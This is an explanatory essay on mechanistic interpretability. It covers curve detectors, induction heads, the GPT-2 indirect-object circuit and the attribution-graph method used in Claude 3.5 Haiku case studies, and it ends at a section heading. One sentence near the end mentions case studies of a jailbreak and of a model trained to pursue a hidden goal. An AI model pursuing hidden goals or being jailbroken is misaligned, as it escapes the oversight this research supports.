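# Attribution graph case studies in Claude models as successor exemplars for circuit analysis

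## What a circuit is, and the examples the field learned from

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for parts of a network with a recognisable function, trace how those parts affect one another, and test their explanation by changing the parts and observing the output. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. An attribution graph is a partial diagram of the steps leading from one prompt to one answer. The paper's case studies include how the model recalls a state capital and how it plans a rhyme.

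Before 2025, newcomers to the field learned from a smaller set of worked examples: a family of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, the "induction heads" of tiny language models, and a group of 26 components in the language model GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence. Whether the Claude cases have replaced these as teaching examples depends partly on what the older cases achieved, which varied considerably.

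### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A program picks one token using the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, and many of the terms researchers use to describe the inside of a transformer come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

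At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Later layers can read whatever earlier layers wrote to the stream, but the stream itself does no processing.

Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at a single position. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has two separable parts. The QK circuit determines how much the head attends to each source token. For a destination token with vector x and a source token with vector y, it computes a score, xᵀ·QK·y, where QK is a matrix fixed in training. A softmax function then turns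 the scores for all the sources into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from each source. It multiplies y by a second fixed matrix, OV, and adds the result to the destination's residual stream in proportion to the weight. Because the two parts are separate, a researcher can record the attention weights on one run, freeze them, and study the rest of the computation. In a model with only attention layers, freezing the attention weights makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method in 2025 when they held Claude's attention patterns fixed on each prompt.

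MLP layers consist of neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They have caused most of the field's difficulties because many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading a concept over several neurons that also serve other purposes.

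That explanation is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew it for InceptionV1, where he and Chris Olah had found the original example. He attributed the mess instead to ordinary faults of architecture and weak tools. He also estimated, from preliminary audits, that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are considered separately. The dispute matters for the Claude work because Lindsey and colleagues cited polysemantic neurons as their reason for studying a more readable substitute for the model's own neurons.

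A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network that responds to a describable property of the input; a single neuron is sometimes a feature. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, though researchers differ over what counts as a part. Olah and colleagues described circuits made of features and the weights between them, while the best-known circuit in GPT-2 is made of whole attention heads. An intervention is a change a researcher makes to a part's activity in the running model to measure the effects downstream. An intervention that switches a part off completely is called an ablation, or knockout.

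### Kuhn's exemplars

The idea that scientists pass on their discipline through solved problems comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used the word "paradigm" so loosely that one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. He clarified it in a postscript dated 1969 and published in the book's second edition in 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry. He proposed the term "disciplinary matrix" for everything the members of a discipline share, from equations to values, and called one element of that matrix "exemplars". Exemplars are the concrete solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, together with some solutions from journals that show working scientists how to do their job.

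Kuhn argued that students learn what a theory means by solving such problems, whereas philosophers had tended to treat them as practice in applying a theory the student already knew. His example is Newton's second law. A student who can recite f = ma does not yet know much, because the law changes its form from one problem to the next. For free fall it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope something hard to recognise as the same law. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises. The difficulty goes away once they see the new problem as like one they have already solved. Kuhn found the same pattern in the history of mechanics. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down an incline as like a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, and Daniel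 Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving an opening by treating the flow as like Huygens's pendulum.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability resembled Kuhn's description of a science without a paradigm, with no consensus on its objects, its methods or how to judge its results. Five years later Lindsey and colleagues called it "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions". But in the postscript Kuhn gave up the view that immature sciences lack paradigms. He decided that competing schools have them too, but that only mature paradigms help scientists identify challenging puzzles and find clues to solving them. So interpretability may well have several exemplars, from different schools, without any of them having settled how the field should work.

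### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The earliest of the three examples comes from InceptionV1, a vision model trained to sort photographs into categories. Nobody trained it to find curves, but its layer 3b contains ten neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation and together cover nearly the full circle. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* covers 1,056 neurons, of which these ten are a small fraction.

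In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curve-detecting neurons because researchers disagreed about what neurons in vision models detect. Researchers broadly accepted that the first layer detects edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curves are between the two in complexity, and they are easy to draw, so researchers can test a neuron on thousands of artificial examples.

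The team tested the neurons in several ways. They generated images to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and every image showed curves. For one neuron, 3b:379, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it, and his labels separated cleanly by activation. Drawn curves in the right orientation raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. When the team rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing as its neighbour started.

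The weakest figure is probably the one for everyday behaviour. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's responses, weighted by strength. Cammarata and colleagues attributed much of the rest to faint curves that the human labeller had missed, and they showed images where this had happened, but the figure still leaves more doubt than the results from drawn stimuli.

There was also evidence from the weights. Each full curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights in that grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier ones find a matching tangent at each point. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) used this reading to set the weights of a network by hand, and its curve neurons respond much like those in the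 trained network across a range of radii and orientations. Few later results in the field have explained a mechanism well enough to build it.

Newcomers could learn from the case to treat a claim about a neuron as falsifiable and to test it with several independent methods, none of them specific to curves. The work was slow, and the team spent months on the curve family after expecting to spend a week. Newcomers could not learn about attention from the case, because InceptionV1 has no attention heads. The curve family was also incomplete, with visible gaps in its orientations. *Curve Detectors* explained these gaps partly by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later filled some of the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity in terms of features, only a few of which are active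 at a time.

### Induction heads

Circuit analysis had to start over for language models, because vision models of that kind have no counterpart to attention heads. Elhage and colleagues began with simple transformers that had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models, they found a mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in the text.

Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. If we treat each word as one token, the model predicts "Sally" as follows.

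1. At the first "Sally", a head in the first layer attends one position back and copies information about "Aunt" into the residual stream there. That position now carries two facts: the token is "Sally", and the token before it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer, the induction head, forms a query from the current token. It compares the query with a key at each earlier position, and the keys come from the information that the first head copied. The query for "Aunt" therefore matches the position that follows "Aunt", which is the position of "Sally".
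3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" from that position to the current one and raises its logit, so "Sally" becomes the likelier next word.

Without the shift in the first step, the query would match the earlier "Aunt" itself, and copying from there would give "Aunt Aunt". The shift also explains why the mechanism takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that "Sally" and the second "Aunt" have no information in common until a head has moved information between positions.

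These steps don't depend on which words are involved, so Elhage and colleagues could test them severely by feeding the model a string of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of which words follow which is useless there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights provided further evidence. The QK matrices of these heads tend to increase attention between matching tokens, and their OV matrices tend to raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues described the statistic they used to check the OV matrices as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

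Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) went further, proposing in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a model to predict better as it sees more of a text. To look for these heads in large models, they defined them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. They followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same phase. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as correlational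 for large models.

Later work justified this caution. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The study measured how well 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, performed a task after ten examples. Ablating function-vector heads severely hurt performance. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads that didn't also score high as function-vector heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads. Part of the conflict with earlier results is over definitions. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much lower a model's prediction error is at the 500th token than at the 50th, and on that measure induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller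 models. Many function-vector heads also begin training as induction heads. The evidence for the induction mechanism itself still holds, but the claim that it explains how large models learn from examples looks wrong, at least for few-shot tasks.

Researchers learned from this case that they could read an exact algorithm out of a transformer's weights and then predict how it behaves on input unlike anything in training. Elhage and colleagues had removed the MLP layers from the models they studied, an omission they described as a major weakness. The practice has continued in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, which also uses two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs.

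### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a modest but real language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and an MLP. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how it completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and others with the same structure. The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect-object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

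The team worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but along one chosen path out of one head they substituted what that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the path had been carrying something the model needed. Repeating this step by step gave them 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which information flows, the circuit works like this:

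- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down its position, which signals that the name has occurred before.
- Previous-token heads and induction heads reach the same result by another route. A previous-token head copies information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and at the second "John" an induction head attends to "went".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and change the queries of the next class of heads so that those heads avoid "John". The position of the first "John" matters more here than the name itself.
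- Name-mover heads, three of them, also act at the final word. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", copy the name and raise its logit.
- Negative name-mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name-mover heads do little until someone knocks out the regular name movers, and then they take over the job.

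Two of these findings were unexpected. The induction heads are the same kind of component that continues "Aunt" with "Sally", but here their output points to an earlier position instead of predicting the next word, so a component need not perform its best-known function on every task. The backup heads are more troubling for researchers who rely on knockouts. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they hardly matter.

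Wang and colleagues also proposed formal criteria for a good circuit, and the 26 heads alone retain 87% of the model's performance by one of them. If the model works by discarding the duplicated name, as they proposed, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

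The analysis leaves much unexplained. It covers attention heads but not the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer knocked out. It also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The sentences come from 15 templates. The researchers chose the task partly because an understandable procedure could solve it, so it is a poor guide to how often such procedures exist. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affect the answer attended to neither name.

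### Three tests of succession

For Kuhn, whether a solved problem is an exemplar depends on how students and researchers use it, not on how famous it is. By that standard, the Claude cases would have to pass three tests to count as successors.

Newcomers learn the method by redoing the cases as well as reading about them, just as Kuhn's physics student had to work the problems as well as read the chapter. The older language-model examples are well suited to this because GPT-2 small is free to download and a two-layer transformer takes little compute to train. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can only repeat the method on another model. The IOI circuit has appeared in so many papers and tutorials that language models can recite it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads when asked, but credits the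 work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

One test of the Claude cases as exemplars is whether they set the accepted standard of proof, showing what a finished answer looks like. The older exemplars set different standards. The curve work gathered independent lines of evidence and ended with a working copy, the first induction-head paper read the algorithm from the weights, and the IOI paper measured how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is removed. The Claude cases would pass if researchers who study other behaviours came to treat an attribution graph backed by interventions as sufficient, and if reviewers and critics accepted that standard.

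One test of these examples is whether later research builds on them. A passing citation should not count. A later study has to take the earlier result as known and use, extend or correct it, as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction heads. The older cases still pass this test in 2026. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) sorts attention heads into the classes that the induction and IOI papers introduced, and takes three of its four duplicate-token heads from the IOI paper. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits when GPT-2 small gets the IOI task wrong. It gives practical reasons for choosing the task: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing literature to compare with. Any newer set of examples starts without such a literature.

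## How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published alongside the Claude case studies, describes the method behind them and tries it on two models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L, a small 18-layer test transformer. Researchers start with a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers. They correct the substitute until it matches the model exactly on one prompt, calculate how much each part contributes to each later part, and discard the parts that contribute little. They then name and group the remaining parts by hand.

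In the running example, 18L completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably has to work out the letters from the words.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can identify the features present before and after an MLP layer, but it doesn't simplify the layer's computation. To learn how a feature before the layer affects one after it, a researcher still has to trace the effect through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The result holds only for the input being studied, because the slope of each nonlinearity depends on what else is active.

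Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which takes the same input and learns to predict the layer's output. The transcoder has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector that determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector that is scaled by that response and added to the output.

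At a single token, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activity depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection on every input. The same method can show which tokens in the model's vocabulary would activate a feature most. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and concluded without using example sentences that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

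A substitute is of little use if people can't interpret its features. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random sparse autoencoder features. The samples are small, so the result supports only rough parity, which was enough for their purposes.

### The cross-layer transcoder

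Those were per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the output of the layer they read from. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) the encoder matrix for that layer and a(ℓ) the list of feature activities there. The encoder equation is

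a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ)).

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Let D(k→ℓ) be the decoder matrix through which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. The CLT's estimate ŷ(ℓ) of the true MLP output y(ℓ) adds up the contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

A PLT would keep only the last term.

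Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of the estimate, summed over layers:

L(reconstruction) = Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖².

The sparsity loss penalises activity. It runs over every feature i in every layer:

L(sparsity) = λ · Σ over ℓ and i of tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i).

Here a_i is the feature's activity, ‖D_i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty roughly tracks the number of active features, and a very active feature adds hardly more to it than a moderately active one. The factor ‖D_i‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, which would not switch any features off.

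The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce, is 21.7%. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and an error of about 11.5%. The well-known case studies are of Haiku, whose CLT is the less accurate of the two.

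CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. A CLT has as many encoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features, but about L/2 times as many decoder parameters, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. A university group can train CLTs for smaller models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

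The CLT's extra decoders make explanations shorter. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to read it. A PLT needs a separate feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive Copenhagen features in the PLT graph, whereas the CLT graph has Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLT.

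The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph is shorter, but it shows a different causal structure. In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph omits this interaction, so it is the less accurate of the two if the original model really works that way.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

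The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's estimate. It can run on any text, but its errors build up from layer to layer. With the best CLT for 18L, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts.

To explain one answer, researchers need a closer match. They build a local replacement model for a single prompt by running the original model on it, recording what happens inside, and making three adjustments:

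- They keep the attention patterns from the original run, so every head looks where it looked then.
- They also keep the normalisation denominators. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, dividing by a measure of the vector's size, and the local model reuses the recorded divisors.
- At every layer and token they add back the error, the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

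The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it farther away. The two models may respond differently when the same change is made to both.

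### Why freezing makes direct effects linear

The adjustments also make it possible to calculate contributions exactly. A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the division in each normalisation, and the neurons of the MLP layers. Freezing turns the first two into multiplication by constants. The CLT's features replace the whole MLP computation, and the remaining errors are constants too, so the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature.

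An earlier feature contributes directly to a later one by adding its decoder vectors to the residual stream. The signal then either stays at its token or moves to another through an attention head, which multiplies it by a frozen attention weight and a fixed OV matrix. The later feature takes the dot product of this signal with its encoder vector. Each step is linear, so doubling the earlier feature's activity doubles its contribution to the later one.

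The statement applies only to direct effects on the second feature's pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold is applied. An indirect effect through a third feature also depends on that feature's threshold, and a small change upstream may switch that feature off. Because the attention patterns are held constant, the graph shows what a head carries from one token to another but does not explain why the head attended to a particular token.

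### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Token nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes represent active features at particular tokens, error nodes represent reconstruction errors, and output nodes represent candidate next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation can't be traced back past them.

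The edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source feature's activity on the prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection in the local replacement model. Token and error nodes have no activity to multiply by, so the embedding or error vector itself takes the place of the source's output. For two features, the strength is

w(s→t) = Σ over ℓ of d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e_t.

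The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J(ℓ→t) combines every path from layer ℓ to t through residual connections and attention heads, with the nonlinearities frozen.

Because everything between the nodes is linear, a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation: h_t = Σ over s of A(s→t). The total includes everything that drives the feature, although some of it may come from error nodes. An output node works in much the same way, except that its input vector is the token's output vector minus the average over the vocabulary. Its edges therefore explain why "DAG" scores higher than an average token.

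Researchers compute all of a node's incoming edges with one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, and repeat this for each node. This is quick once the transcoders exist. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report times from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one, with each graph limited to its 7,500 most influential features.

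The part of w(s→t) that stays at one token and passes through no attention head is the same on every prompt. It equals the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors in between. These values are called global weights, and in principle they describe a circuit on all prompts. They are hard to use because millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that never fire together may still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest global weights of a "say a game name" feature in 18L, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Reweighting the list by how often the features fire together made many more of the connections interpretable. But the reweighted values depend heavily on these co-activation statistics and handle inhibition badly, since a feature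 that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time.

### Influence: a worked example

Edges measure direct effects, but most features affect the answer through other features. To find out how much a node matters overall, Ameisen and colleagues add up all the paths from it to the output.

They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide by the total input of the target node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. From here on, A means the matrix of these shares. An entry of A² gives the total strength of all two-step paths between two nodes, an entry of A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

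B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because no path in the graph leads back to its start.

The graph in this example and its numbers are invented. A model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has two token nodes ("Dallas" and "capital"), two features ("Texas" and "say Austin"), one error node and one output (the token "Austin").

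| Target node | Incoming edges | Shares of input |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 from Dallas, 1 from the error node | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| "say Austin" | 2 from "Texas", 2 from capital | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output "Austin" | 4 from "say Austin", 1 from Dallas | 0.8 and 0.2 |

"Say Austin" provides 0.8 of the output's input, so its influence is 0.8. "Texas" and capital each provide half of the input to "say Austin", so each has an influence of 0.4. Dallas contributes 0.2 through its direct edge to the output and 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 through "Texas" and "say Austin", for a total of 0.5. The error node reaches the output only through "Texas" and "say Austin", so its influence is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1.

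Dallas, capital and the error node have no inputs of their own, so every path traced backwards ends at one of them, and their influences sum to 1. Influence measures how important a node is, regardless of whether it promotes or suppresses the output. If the direct edge from Dallas were −1 instead of 1, Dallas would partly suppress "Austin", but its influence would still be 0.5.

### The replacement and completeness scores

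The replacement score is the share of this influence that starts at token nodes rather than error nodes. In the invented graph it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so a reader can trace 90% of the influence back to the prompt.

The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. An error early in a chain disqualifies the whole chain from the replacement score, but the completeness score still counts the later links. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, only the "Texas" node gets part of its input from errors. If the output node has a weight of 1, the completeness score is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 2.2, or about 0.95.

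The difference between completeness and replacement scores matters when people compare transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the PLT graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. Judged by completeness alone, the cross-layer design would hardly seem worthwhile. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but those figures aren't directly comparable with 18L's because the models and prompts differ.

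Good reconstruction does not guarantee a good graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between their predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. PLTs with an extra linear connection from input to output had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally no better. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the set of features with the best scores on both measures reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse than another set, with a normalised error of 0.167 compared with 0.162.

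Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through nodes that someone could in principle interpret, not whether the original model uses the same mechanism.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs readable. Pruning at these thresholds typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

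To measure the effect of pruning, researchers recalculate the replacement and completeness scores, counting the removed nodes as errors. Suppose someone removes "Texas" from the invented graph. Its contribution of 2 to "say Austin" now belongs to an error node with an influence of 0.4. The replacement score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the completeness score drops from 0.95 to 0.78.

Ameisen and colleagues give real figures for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

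| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default pruning setting leaves 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. Raising completeness to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes, all of which a person would have to interpret. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best graphs of a given size come from transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs. Pruning then removes the surplus. Training a transcoder to be very sparse from the start discards information that selective pruning could have kept.

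### Labels and supernodes

The steps up to this point are automated. The remaining nodes are numbered features, and a researcher has to decide what each one means, usually from text excerpts in which the feature is active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers are the easiest to name, since many respond to a particular word. Many late features promote a particular word and get labels such as "say DAG". The features in between tend to be more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

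Several features often play the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. The boxes in the published diagrams are supernodes.

Supernodes are needed because a CLT can split what people consider one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some. In larger CLTs, the features were even more specialised. A "say during" supernode would therefore have to contain different features for different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

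Grouping features into supernodes takes a good deal of judgement. In a graph explaining why 18L completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one feature in the Michael Jordan supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. The researchers kept it because it contributes on this prompt in the same way as the others. They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In the Haiku cases, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so the results could not influence their choices.

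The simplified diagrams lose more information than the pruned graphs, and nobody has measured how much. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score the diagrams for sufficiency, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The second acronym's completeness score of 0.70 applies to its pruned graph of 55 nodes, not to a diagram with a handful of boxes. Neuronpedia, a public website where people build and share these graphs, does score hand-made diagrams. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores give credit only for features that the user has grouped. A Neuronpedia score may therefore measure something different from a score of the same name for an unpruned graph.

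### The finished acronym graph

The finished graph for "DAG" has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word excite features for saying its first letter in the right position. These letter features excite a "say DAG" group, with the first two letters acting through an intermediate "say DA_" group. Other features represent being inside an acronym and the N already being there. "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph omits.

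The graph is a hypothesis about 18L, and Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening in 18L itself. The usual way to suppress a feature is to change what it writes to the residual stream, but a CLT feature writes to many layers. Changing all of those outputs during an ordinary run would count some effects twice, because the change at layer 2 would already affect layer 3 before the separate change there was applied. In a method they call constrained patching, they instead calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold those outputs fixed, and let the model run normally from the end of the range. Attention patterns stay frozen here as well.

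For each supernode, the researchers reversed the sign of its features' activities and recorded the effects downstream. As the graph predicts, suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". The experiment supports the order of the steps better than it supports the graph's numbers, because the size of the effects is harder to interpret. Suppressing "say _A", a supernode with only one feature, barely changed the output at this strength and had a clear effect only at five times the strength. For each supernode, the researchers also reported the range of layers in which suppression reduced the answer's score the most.

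Lindsey and colleagues applied the same procedure to Haiku to study recall, rhyme, addition, refusals, unknown names, multilingual processing, medical diagnosis, a jailbreak, and the honesty of written-out reasoning. They also applied it to a model trained to pursue a hidden goal.

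## Two-hop recall: the capital of the state containing Dallas

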